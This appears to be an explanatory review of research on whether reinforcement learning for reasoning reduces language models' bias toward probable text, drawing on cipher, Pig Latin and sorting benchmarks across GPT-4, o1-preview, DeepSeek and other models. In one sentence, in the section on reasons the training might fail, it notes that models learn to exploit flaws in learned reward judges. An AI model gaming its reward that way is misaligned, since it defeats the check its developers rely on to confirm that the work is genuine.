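# Does reinforcement learning for reasoning reduce or remove language models' bias toward likely text?

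## The bias and the training that might reduce it

Likelihood bias is the tendency of a language model to favour text that was probable in its training data, even when the task has one correct answer that does not depend on probability. A model with this bias reverses a list of words more reliably when the result is an ordinary sentence than when it is gibberish, although the procedure is the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traced the bias to how developers train language models and measured it in two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also found it in models from Anthropic, Meta and Google.

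Developers have since added reasoning training, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and receives a reward when its final answer passes an automatic check. The reward does not favour likely text, so this training might reduce or remove the bias. It might instead make models more accurate overall without changing the bias.

### Next-word prediction and the argument for a bias

A language model is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of writing, mostly from the Internet, and run the model over it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is often a whole word and sometimes a fragment of one. After "I wrote a", a good model gives a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that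 determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats.

Internet text contains sums, summaries and translations, so a model that predicts it well learns to add, summarize and translate. For example, predicting what follows "17 + 34 =" amounts to doing arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues argue that the model also learns habits that suit prediction but cause problems in tasks that are not really prediction. They compare this with the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and causes back pain because people walk on two.

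Their argument for the bias runs through Bayes' rule. Suppose the model's job is to find the most probable output for a given input. Then

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

and since P(input) is the same for every candidate, the winner is the output with the largest product P(input|output) × P(output). The first factor is the fit between a candidate and the input. The second is the prior, meaning how probable the candidate is as a piece of text before anyone looks at the input.

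If a task has exactly one right answer, the prior should be irrelevant, because every other candidate has a fit of zero, and zero times any prior is zero. But a neural network usually gives some wrong candidates a fit slightly above zero, and one of them can then outrank the right answer if its prior is high enough.

One example involves a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence encoded with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. The correct decoding said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "were changed for security reasons". The input contained "punagrq", the rot-13 form of "chanted", which differs by one letter from "punatrq", the rot-13 form of "changed".

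Suppose the model estimates the fit as 0.9 for "chanted", the correct word, and 0.05 for "changed", but "changed" is 100 times more likely in that sentence. Counting the prior of "chanted" as 1, multiplying fit by prior gives 0.9 for "chanted" and 5 for "changed", so the model picks the wrong word. If its estimate of the fit for "changed" fell to 0.005, the products would be 0.9 and 0.5, and it would pick the right word with the same priors. A model can therefore stop making this error by getting better at reading the cipher, without becoming less biased toward likely words.

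McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it computed these two factors, not that it computes them internally.

They also tested the idea by replacing one word by hand in each of a set of ordinary sentences and encoding the result in rot-13. The new word was grammatical but unlikely, and at most two letter changes away from the original. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the original word more often than they produced the correct one. For example, "owl" became "own" and "otters" became "others". With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, one of its answers was the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This is what one would expect if all candidates fit the ciphertext almost equally well, so that the answer depended almost entirely on the prior.

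These errors are better evidence for the argument than low scores are, because a low score can have many causes, whereas the argument predicts which wrong answer should appear. The same habit can be useful, for instance when the input really does contain a typing error.

### Output probability, task frequency and input probability

The argument led McCoy and colleagues to expect accuracy to rise with three quantities, though more often with some than with others. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, apart from the question asked. Task frequency is how often a task, or a particular variant of it, appears in pretraining text. Input probability is how likely the text of the question is.

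Task frequency and input probability affect how well a model learns the relation between inputs and outputs. A model trained on few examples of a task, or of a particular string, will have a noisy estimate of that relation. Rare inputs often do no harm, because neural networks usually handle new examples that resemble old ones. But accuracy suffers when the answer depends on having seen that exact input. For example, nobody can work out a basketball player's date of birth from his name. All five models in the journal version did much worse on the birthdays of rarely mentioned people, while input probability made little or no difference on most other tasks. Networks generalize less easily to unfamiliar tasks than to unfamiliar inputs, so the authors expected task frequency to affect accuracy more consistently.

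Output probability should have the broadest effect. Whenever the model is at all uncertain about the answer, for whatever reason, the prior helps determine which answer it gives. Networks almost never assign a probability of exactly one, so this is nearly always the case.

GPT-4 did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. In the 2023 tests, it decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The inherent difficulty of shifting letters would not predict this gap. McCoy and colleagues counted shifts in C4, a large public collection of web text, and found that 1, 3 and 13 are the common ones. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on sorting in the first order and 32% in the second. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order occur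 about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on those.

To measure the effect of output probability, the experimenters needed answers that differed in likelihood and in as little else as possible. For the likely set they took 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service, choosing ones in which no single word was very surprising to GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model. For the less likely set they ran the same sentences through RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and swapped words for others of the same length that were improbable in context but still grammatical. For the unlikely set they shuffled the words of the less likely sentences, leaving the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages as follows:

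- Likely: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Less likely: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Unlikely: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-2 also served as the independent measure of output probability. Its average log-probability was −58.4 for the likely sentences, −86.3 for the less likely and −144.5 for the unlikely, where a figure closer to zero means likelier text. The rot-13 versions, which the models had to read, all averaged between −302 and −307, so the inputs were about equally improbable in all three conditions even though the answers differed widely. The unlikely sentences have shuffled words, which makes them ungrammatical as well as improbable. The less likely set is therefore the fairer test of how models handle sentences that are improbable but grammatical.

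The following table gives GPT-4's accuracy in the 2023 tests by McCoy and colleagues, who used the June 2023 version and asked it to answer directly.

| Task | What varies | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output probability | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output probability | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | Output probability | 83% | 28% |
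| Swapping each article with the word before it | Output probability | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym from first letters | Output probability | 76% | 67% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Task frequency | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Input probability | 21% | 11% |

Pig Latin, a children's code, moves the opening consonants of each word to its end and adds "-ay". It appears twice in the table because it was used for two comparisons. The 83% and 28% are for likely and unlikely English answers, and the 42% and 23% are for a common and a rare variant of the code. The variants differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. Most figures come from 100 items each, so the ten-point gap in the last row is only about twice its standard error. The acronym gap is small but comes from 1,000 items per condition. In the article-swapping task, the likely answers also had likely inputs,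 so it took extra experiments to attribute the gap mainly to the output.

These figures come from a model that developers have long since surpassed. They provide a baseline and show that a competent model can have gaps of forty points or more on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that items with unlikely answers are harder for a language model than items with likely ones, not that any item is impossible. Because this claim is comparative, they could use plain prompts as long as both conditions got the same treatment. GPT-4 beat the smaller GPT-3.5 on almost every task but showed the same pattern, with higher scores. Even a model that scores 100% on both sets does not contradict the claim, since the test may have become too easy to show a difference. Better scores alone therefore can't establish whether the bias has gone.

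### Reasoning training, step by step

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Users could get older models to write one by asking. Reasoning training makes models write one routinely and favors some of the resulting chains over others.

The clearest published example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes in detail. The company began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions written by people. A short template told the model to reason first and answer afterwards. Training then repeated one cycle for 10,400 steps:

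1. Take 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic, and have the current model write 16 complete answers to each, chain of thought included.
2. Check each final answer by rule. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with the known solution. For code, it runs a set of tests. A further reward of equal weight goes to answers in the required format.
3. Compare each answer's reward with the average for its own group of 16.
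4. Adjust the parameters so that answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so.

The comparison in the third step is what gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper alternative to an older method that trains a second large network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO uses the group average instead. If the rewards in a group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the score of answer $i$, its advantage, is

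$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The adjustment applies to the whole answer, so every word in a successful chain of thought becomes more probable, including any that contributed nothing. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the numerator of the advantage is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the question.

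Two limits keep the training stable. One caps how far a single update can move the probability of an answer. The other, the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. The penalty was weak in R1-Zero. Its coefficient was 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and every 400 steps the company replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained.

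DeepSeek-AI placed no constraint on the reasoning, but the chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The better-known DeepSeek-R1 was trained by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example texts, about 800,000 of them in one stage, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). This kind of fine-tuning is again next-word prediction, on selected texts. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence than R1 of what the rewards do by themselves.

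### Why the training might weaken the bias, and why it might not

The main reason for optimism is that a rule comparing the final answer with the correct one gives no reward for fluency. If the right word is "chanted", then "changed" gets zero reward however natural it sounds, and its advantage is negative whenever another sample in the group got the word right. Training with this rule therefore sometimes counteracts pretraining, which pushes the model toward whatever usually comes next. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, raises the possibility that departing from next-word prediction makes a model less prone to the weaknesses that next-word prediction causes.

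The chain of thought may help as well. A model that decodes rot-13 one letter at a time splits the task into small steps, such as finding the letter 13 places before "g". At each step it can assign nearly all its probability to one answer, which leaves the prior less influence. But when McCoy and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work step by step, its accuracy on ciphers rose substantially, yet it still did better on likely answers and common shifts. If reinforcement learning removes the bias, then, the rewards must add something that step-by-step prompting did not provide.

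Reasoning training may not reduce the bias, because it starts from a base model that has already absorbed the statistics of Internet text, and it reinforces only answers that the model itself writes. If the true answer is so improbable that none of the 16 samples contains it, every sample fails and the model doesn't change. The training questions also aren't chosen for having unlikely answers. On ordinary mathematics problems, the answer that sounds right may well be right most of the time, in which case the reward reinforces the model's reliance on its prior. Replacing the rule with a learned judge could make the bias worse. The judge in *DeepSeekMath* was also built from a language model and might share the same bias. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, though its reason was that models learn to exploit the judges' flaws.

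McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the bias could survive inside the chain of thought. Each step is itself generated text, so the model can slip toward the more likely word there, as it can in a final answer. It may also, in effect, consider several lines of reasoning and choose the one that ends in a plausible-sounding result. Something like this seems to have happened in o1-preview, whose accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. OpenAI does not show users the model's chain of thought, so researchers cannot use these scores to distinguish between the two explanations.

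## Tests on o1-preview and later reasoning models

In October 2024, McCoy and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether reasoning training removes likelihood bias. They gave OpenAI's o1-preview some of the tests they had built for GPT-4, using the model version dated 12 September 2024 at its default settings. OpenAI had disclosed little about how the model works. It hid the chain of thought but reported how many tokens, known as thinking tokens, it contained.

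### Output probability in o1-preview

McCoy and colleagues varied how likely the answer was in four tasks: decoding shift ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping each article with the word before it, and reversing a list of words. In all four, o1-preview did better when the answer was likely. On the ciphers, it decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely.

GPT-4 had scored 51% on likely sentences in rot-13 and 13% on unlikely ones, so o1-preview did about as well on the hardest sentences as GPT-4 had on the easy ones. The gap between o1-preview's best and worst scores was no smaller than GPT-4's, but percentage points are a poor way to compare models that differ so much in overall accuracy.

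The improvement over earlier models was especially clear in article swapping, where GPT-4 had got only 2% of the unlikely sentences right. o1-preview showed that language models could do the task, but it still did better on the likely sentences, as had all five older models plotted alongside it.

### Task frequency and the harder tests

The results for task frequency looked quite different at first. McCoy and colleagues used five pairs of tasks, each with one variant that is common in Internet text and one that is rare: decoding shift ciphers, writing Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a linear function and sorting words. In the acronym pair, the common variant uses the first letter of each word and the rare one uses the second. Every earlier model had scored very differently on the two variants in at least some pairs. o1-preview's scores on the two variants were close in every pair.

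This could mean that the model was no longer sensitive to how common a task is. It could also be a ceiling effect, in which the test is too easy to show a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder.

In the original sorting task, a model could usually sort the words by their first letters alone. The new lists contained only words beginning with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. On these lists, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

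On ciphers, the model did about equally well with a shift of 13, the common one, and a shift of 12 when the sentences were likely. When the sentences were of medium or low likelihood, it did better with a shift of 13.

The cipher result is consistent with explaining the bias by fit and prior. If a model decodes a rare cipher slightly less reliably, it will get an occasional letter wrong. It can correct the error in an ordinary sentence, because the surrounding words make the right word easy to guess. When the sentence is unlikely, the context helps less or suggests the wrong word, and the error appears in the answer. A test that uses only ordinary sentences can therefore miss an effect of task frequency.

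The two ciphers differ in more than frequency, however. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction, whereas a model shifting by 12 can go the wrong way. This makes a shift of 12 slightly harder for reasons other than rarity, but it probably can't explain the whole difference. Going the wrong way produces gibberish even when the correct answer is an unlikely sentence made of real words, and a model that checks its work should notice. The sorting result has a similar weakness, because sorting in reverse may take an extra step if the model sorts forwards first. In the control with numbers, GPT-4 did equally well in ascending and descending order, which makes this explanation less likely.

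### Thinking tokens as a measure of difficulty

McCoy and colleagues could use token counts to compare difficulty even when accuracy was 100%. If a model gets every item right but needs a much longer chain of thought for some, those items are presumably harder for it. In all four output-probability tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

In the acronym task, token counts show an effect that accuracy alone would not suggest. o1-preview scored 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens to take the second letter of each word than to take the first. It also used far more tokens for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13. On the other three pairs, the counts were nearly the same, so rare tasks did not always take more tokens.

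Token counts need careful interpretation because a chain of thought can be long for several reasons. The published figures are medians over all the items in a group, including those the model got wrong. If failed attempts run long, a difference in tokens partly reflects the difference in accuracy. This can't explain the difference on acronyms, where the model almost never failed. A possible explanation there is that finding the second letter of a word takes more spelling out than finding the first, because language models receive text in chunks that often span several letters.

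A long chain of reasoning is not always a sign of a hard problem, since a model might also solve an item quickly and then keep checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to keep returning to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, and that beyond a certain length, extra reasoning can make its performance worse.

A model that rechecks unlikely answers more often than likely ones is still affected by the likelihood of the text, but it may only take longer and not make more mistakes. The token counts for o1-preview are good evidence that it was sensitive to probability, but weaker evidence that unlikely items were harder to solve. Because the chain of thought was hidden, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether those items were harder or o1-preview just rechecked its answers to them more often.

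### What the o1-preview study can establish

McCoy and colleagues concluded that optimizing a model for reasoning can reduce its sensitivity to probability but might not eliminate it. They attributed o1's high scores to reasoning training and its remaining bias to next-word prediction. Their explanation assumes that o1 had substantial ordinary pretraining, which they thought probable although OpenAI had not documented it.

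The evidence that o1-preview still has the bias is fairly strong, since the bias appeared in four tasks and in two measures. There is much weaker evidence that reasoning training reduced it, because the researchers had no access to o1-preview's base model and could not test the same model before and after the training. Instead, they compared o1-preview with older models, using scores from their earlier study. Those models differ from o1-preview in their pretraining data and probably in many other ways.

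The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of writing out steps. GPT-4 answered directly in the baseline tests, while o1-preview always reasoned first. GPT-4 improved a good deal on ciphers when prompted to work step by step, so prompting alone would have produced some of o1-preview's advantage.

The high cost of running o1-preview also limited the study, and McCoy and colleagues left out the tasks with large numbers of examples. The results cover one closed model on a subset of the original tasks. Co-author Shunyu Yao had joined OpenAI by then but, according to the paper, took no part in its speculation about how o1 works.

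As a possible remedy, McCoy and colleagues suggested adding components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python code. A model that writes and runs a decoding program can get every item right even if the text it generates is as biased as before. Tests of newer systems therefore have to turn such tools off to measure the effects of the model's training.

### Real words and nonsense words in Caesar ciphers

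In May 2025, Musawi and Lu tried a more extreme contrast in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. Their main concern was contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. They chose the Caesar cipher, another name for the shift cipher, because anyone can generate unlimited new test items for it.

They used 25 short texts in English words, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 in random strings, such as "olksad twuqwej", each with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. The models had to encode some texts and decode others. Only the decoding tasks test the effect of output probability, because their correct answers are English in one condition and nonsense in the other. The correct answers to the encoding tasks look like gibberish in both conditions.

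The effect was large in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. With an open-ended prompt, it wrote out the mapping for every letter before answering. It decoded 100% of the English texts at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9, compared with 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense texts.

In one error, GPT-4o correctly listed all twelve letters of the answer, "rakibo zlmqwe", one by one, but then wrote "ranker zlmqwe". It had already decoded the letters, but it replaced "rakibo" with a real word when it put them together.

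Musawi and Lu explain the gap mainly by memorization: the training data may have included certain English words alongside their encoded forms. This is plausible for a shift of 3, which is common on the web, but less so for shifts of 6 and 9. It also doesn't explain "ranker" well, since the model had just written down the correct letters, and likelihood bias is the simpler explanation there. Nonsense strings may also be harder because a model's vocabulary splits them into unusual fragments. The shuffled sentences in the o1-preview study avoid this problem because they still consist of real words.

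GPT-4o also wrote programs for the cipher, and all of them gave the right answer for both kinds of text when the researchers ran them. So the model could write the procedure correctly as code but applied it unreliably in its own output.

Musawi and Lu compared the reasoning model in their study, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, with Qwen2.5-32B, a conventional model of the same size. When encoding English texts, QwQ-32B scored 20%, 8% and 8% at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, while Qwen2.5-32B scored zero at all three. QwQ-32B encoded 4% of the nonsense texts at a shift of 3 and none at the other shifts, and it decoded none at any shift. Qwen2.5-32B decoded 8% of the nonsense texts at a shift of 3 and scored zero on all other tests with nonsense texts. Each percentage is based on 25 texts, so 8% is two texts.

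These results don't establish that reasoning training helped with English but not with nonsense, because the experimenters capped every answer at 1,024 tokens, which is very little for a model that writes long chains of thought. They report that QwQ-32B often questioned its decoded text because it was nonsense, and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Its zeros for decoding therefore don't show that it was unable to decode. Even a comparison with English texts under the same cap would exaggerate any gap in ability, because the model has less reason to doubt an answer that makes sense. The experimenters also stored the model's parameters at 4-bit precision, which may have reduced its accuracy.

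Musawi and Lu couldn't run a proper experiment on DeepSeek-R1, which came out while they were writing, because its server was too unstable. On 14 February 2025 they tried only the text that GPT-4o had got wrong. R1 decoded it correctly, after a long chain of thought in which it repeatedly questioned its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". It then failed all five times they asked it to encode the same text, swapping two neighbouring letters in four attempts and getting one letter wrong in the other.

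These encoding errors don't look like likelihood bias, since none of them made the answer closer to English. The model's visible chain of thought in the decoding attempt shows behavior that might help explain o1-preview's token counts. The model treated the unlikeliness of a correct answer as evidence against it and spent many more tokens before keeping the answer. But this is only an anecdote, based on one text on one day.

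### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on CipherBank

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. It uses 262 short texts containing invented private data, such as personal details, police records and bank transactions, each encrypted with nine ciphers, for 2,358 problems. Each problem gave the model three encrypted texts with their solutions, from which it had to work out the rule and decrypt a new text. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly.

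The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek gave V3 further training of its own and R1's training combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example texts.

R1 solved 25.9% of the problems and V3 solved 9.9%. On rot-13, R1 solved 73% and V3 solved 32%. When Li and colleagues stated the algorithm in the prompt, the overall scores rose to 57.7% for R1 and 17.8% for V3. R1's lead grew from 16 points to 40, which suggests that its main strength was applying a rule rather than discovering one.

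Li and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into six types. The type closest to likelihood bias, which they call semantic inference, is plausible text that the cipher does not support. In one case, a model changed a sergeant in the homicide department to a manager in the finance department.

They report each type as a share of a model's errors. V3 made more errors than R1, so the shares are hard to compare directly. Multiplying each share by the model's total number of errors gives the following counts.

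| Type of error | V3, rot-13 | R1, rot-13 | V3, all ciphers | R1, all ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but invented text | 28 | 3 | 106 | 51 |
| Same meaning, rearranged | 9 | 15 | 106 | 324 |
| Wrong name | 99 | 21 | 581 | 398 |
| Missing or extra text | 19 | 28 | 183 | 378 |
| Failure to decrypt | 21 | 1 | 1,160 | 574 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| All errors | 177 | 70 | 2,152 | 1,747 |

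The rot-13 columns cover 262 problems and the others 2,358. V3's totals include 214 errors on reversed text, the number implied by both its error shares and its scores on short and long texts. The paper's main table gives V3 a higher score on reversed text than that number implies.

Rot-13 allows the fairest comparison, because both models could usually read it. Invented text fell from 28 cases in V3 to 3 in R1. Wrong names fell from 99 to 21, and in some of these, too, likely text replaced the correct text. In one of the paper's examples, "Ledia" became "Learn". In another, "Jane Doe" became "John Doe", and an entry about genetic testing became one about gender identity. R1 made fewer errors of the kind that likelihood bias predicts.

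Reasoning training may not be what prevents invented text. OpenAI's o1-mini, also a reasoning model, produced invented text on 19 of the 262 rot-13 problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues do not count as a reasoning model, produced none on that cipher and had the highest overall score of the 18 models they tested, at 45.1%. Invented text seems to become rare when a model reads the cipher well, however it learned to do so. In the worked example with "chanted" and "changed", better reading was also enough to correct the error.

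R1 also rearranged a text while keeping its meaning much more often than V3 did, in 324 cases against 106. Nearly a third of R1's cases came from the cipher that writes the text backwards, on which R1 did worse than V3. In one such error, "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles" came out as "Name: Ledia; Nationality: American; Address: Los Angeles".

Here the models replaced correct text with more probable text, but the prompt may have made that text probable. The worked examples that Li and colleagues showed the models were mostly lists of labelled fields, and the rearranged answer has the same form. A model also has to decrypt a text before it can rearrange it, so a better decoder has more chances to make this error. The increase therefore isn't good evidence that R1 is more biased toward Internet text than V3. The errors do show that a model can recover the content of a text through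 reasoning and still fail to copy it out exactly.

Two smaller experiments in *CipherBank* changed the texts themselves. The first compared private data with familiar writing such as quotations from Shakespeare. The second added noise to the 40 texts with the lowest perplexity, meaning those to which a Llama model assigned the highest probability per token. For instance, "Card Number" became "Card Numbr", and the last digit of the number became the word "four". The table gives average accuracy in per cent, over nine ciphers for the first experiment and six for the second.

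| Model | Familiar writing | Private data | Low-perplexity texts | Same texts with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5 | 12.5 | 22.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6 | 29.4 | 38.5 | 10.4 |
| o1-mini | 44.0 | 29.0 | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.1 | 49.3 | 59.2 | 25.1 |

All four models did much better on likely text, whether or not they had reasoning training. R1 beat V3 in every column, but the average advantage from likely text was almost the same for both, at about 17 points. Whether R1 showed more or less of the bias than V3 depended on the cipher. The advantage was 52 points for V3 and 27 for R1 on rot-13, but 18 for V3 and 46 for R1 on reversed text.

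Neither experiment isolates output probability as well as the sentence sets that McCoy and colleagues used. A model that decrypts a few words of a famous quotation may be able to recite the rest from memory. Private data contains names and code numbers that a model can't predict from context. Noise makes a text less likely but also adds odd punctuation and sometimes extra words, which give a model more chances to make a mistake when one wrong character counts as failure. The sets were also small. The comparison with familiar writing apparently used 23 texts of each kind, since most of the scores are multiples of 1/23.

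*CipherBank* is therefore evidence that R1 and o1-mini were still sensitive to the likelihood of the text. It is much weaker evidence about whether reasoning training changed that sensitivity.

### Tests of newer models

As of October 2026, a limited search for tests of newer models, using the names GPT-5, o3 and Claude, found no test that varies output probability in a model released in 2026. The o1-preview study is still the most direct behavioural evidence, but its scores describe a model from September 2024 and are not an estimate of how current models would do.

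Two papers from 2026 study closely related questions. *Rashid* (2026) uses ciphers to study how models learn an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt. The researchers enciphered texts in several languages and asked GPT-5.1 to decipher them, then translate them into English. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, the model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English, though for Hindi it also made scattered guesses such as Nepali and German. When the prompt left out the meanings of the words, the deciphered text was unrelated to the original.

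English is by far the most common language on the web, so this result looks like a preference for familiar text in a much newer model. But the experiment didn't compare likely texts with unlikely ones. The task was also very hard, and a model that can't read a cipher at all can do little except guess from its prior, as GPT-4 did with Hamlet's soliloquy.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) gave models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model. The paper used this setup to test a method for estimating a model's prior over shifts.

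That prior concerns which version of a task a model expects, so it relates to task frequency, not to the likelihood of the answer as text. The paper applies the method to two lightweight model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. Applying it to a reasoning model and its base model could show whether the training changed the prior itself, which accuracy scores alone cannot show.

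## When a bias counts as reduced and when as removed

McCoy and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their o1-preview study that optimizing a model for reasoning "can mitigate but might not fully overcome" its sensitivity to probability. Whether the training mitigated it depends on how sensitivity is measured.

The probability gap is a model's accuracy on items with likely answers minus its accuracy on items with unlikely answers, all else equal. When training makes a model more accurate, the scores can change in several ways:

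- Accuracy rises on likely and unlikely answers alike, and the gap stays.
- Accuracy rises more on unlikely answers, and the gap narrows.
- A ceiling effect hides the gap, and a harder test would bring it back.
- Accuracy no longer depends on output probability, however hard the items are.

Only the last of these counts as removal. A narrower gap is a reduction, perhaps a large one, but the model still does better when the answer is likely. A ceiling effect is not evidence either way.

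The best evidence that a bias has been removed would come from a test on which a model makes many mistakes, but equally often on likely and unlikely answers.

Experimenters can vary difficulty and likelihood separately in a counting task. In the 2023 tests, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 count lists of 1 to 100 items. They picked out the numbers that are at least twice as common in web text as the two numbers on either side, and compared the models' accuracy on those numbers and on their neighbours. The common numbers and their neighbours have the same average size, so list length can't explain a difference in accuracy. Both models did much better on the common numbers. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. An unbiased model might still get worse as the lists grew longer, but it would do as well on 29 as on 30. The o1-preview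 study did not include this task.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the cipher

GPT-4 and o1-preview were scored on the same cipher sentences, 100 per condition, since McCoy and colleagues refer readers of the o1-preview study to their 2023 paper for the datasets. They don't state how many of the sentences o1-preview received, but it was probably all 100. o1-preview's score of 99.9% on one of the acronym tasks is possible only with several hundred items, which suggests that they ran that task's much larger set in full. The calculations below assume 100 sentences per condition.

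| Measure | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on likely sentences | 51% | 92% |
| Accuracy on unlikely sentences | 13% | 47% |
| Gap in percentage points | 38 | 45 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Accuracy on likely ÷ accuracy on unlikely | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Error rate on unlikely ÷ error rate on likely | 1.8 | 6.6 |

The log-odds of an accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero when p is 50%. On this scale, o1-preview's accuracies of 92% and 47% become 2.44 and −0.12, a gap of 2.56.

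"Mitigate" is a fair description of the first two rows, since o1-preview was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both likely and unlikely sentences. It also fits the ratio of accuracy on likely sentences to accuracy on unlikely ones, which was 3.9 for GPT-4 and 2 for o1-preview. But the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of sentence is larger for o1-preview, in both percentage points and log-odds. o1-preview also failed 6.6 times as often on unlikely sentences as on likely ones, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4.

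The two ratios can move in opposite directions because one compares successes and the other compares failures. As both accuracies approach 100%, their ratio has to approach 1, even if nearly all the remaining errors are on unlikely sentences. The same results could therefore be used to argue that the bias had shrunk, by quoting the ratio of accuracies, or that it had grown, by quoting the ratio of errors. Log-odds takes account of both ratios. Their product is about 7 for GPT-4 and 13 for o1-preview, and the logarithms of those products are the log-odds gaps in the table.

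There is also a theoretical reason to prefer log-odds. Suppose a model is choosing between the right answer and a single wrong one, and its odds of choosing the right one equal the ratio of their products of fit and prior. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{\text{fit of right answer}}{\text{fit of wrong answer}} + \ln\frac{\text{prior of right answer}}{\text{prior of wrong answer}}$$

If the model gets better at reading the cipher, the first term grows. If it grows equally for likely and unlikely answers, accuracy rises on both and the gap between their log-odds stays the same. That gap shrinks if the model starts to give the prior less weight. A change in the log-odds gap is therefore better evidence about the bias than a change in the accuracy gap in percentage points, although real sentences offer many wrong candidates and a model may not improve equally on likely and unlikely answers.

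McCoy and colleagues checked the statistical significance of their 2023 results with logistic regressions, which use the same scale, the log-odds of a correct answer. They controlled for input probability, input length and output length. They reported no such regression for o1-preview.

The gap in points also depends on how much text counts as one item. In the 2023 tests, a sentence counted as correct only if all of it was right, and the sentences averaged about 20 tokens. If every token in a sentence had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-4's scores would correspond to 96.6% of tokens in likely sentences and 90.2% in unlikely ones, and o1-preview's to 99.6% and 96.2%. Between GPT-4 and o1-preview, the per-token gap falls by about half, from 6.5 points to 3.3, while the log-odds gap still rises, from 1.1 to 2.2. These figures are rough, because errors in the same sentence are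 surely not independent, but they show that the same answers can give a gap in points that widens from one model to the other when scored by sentence and narrows when scored by token.

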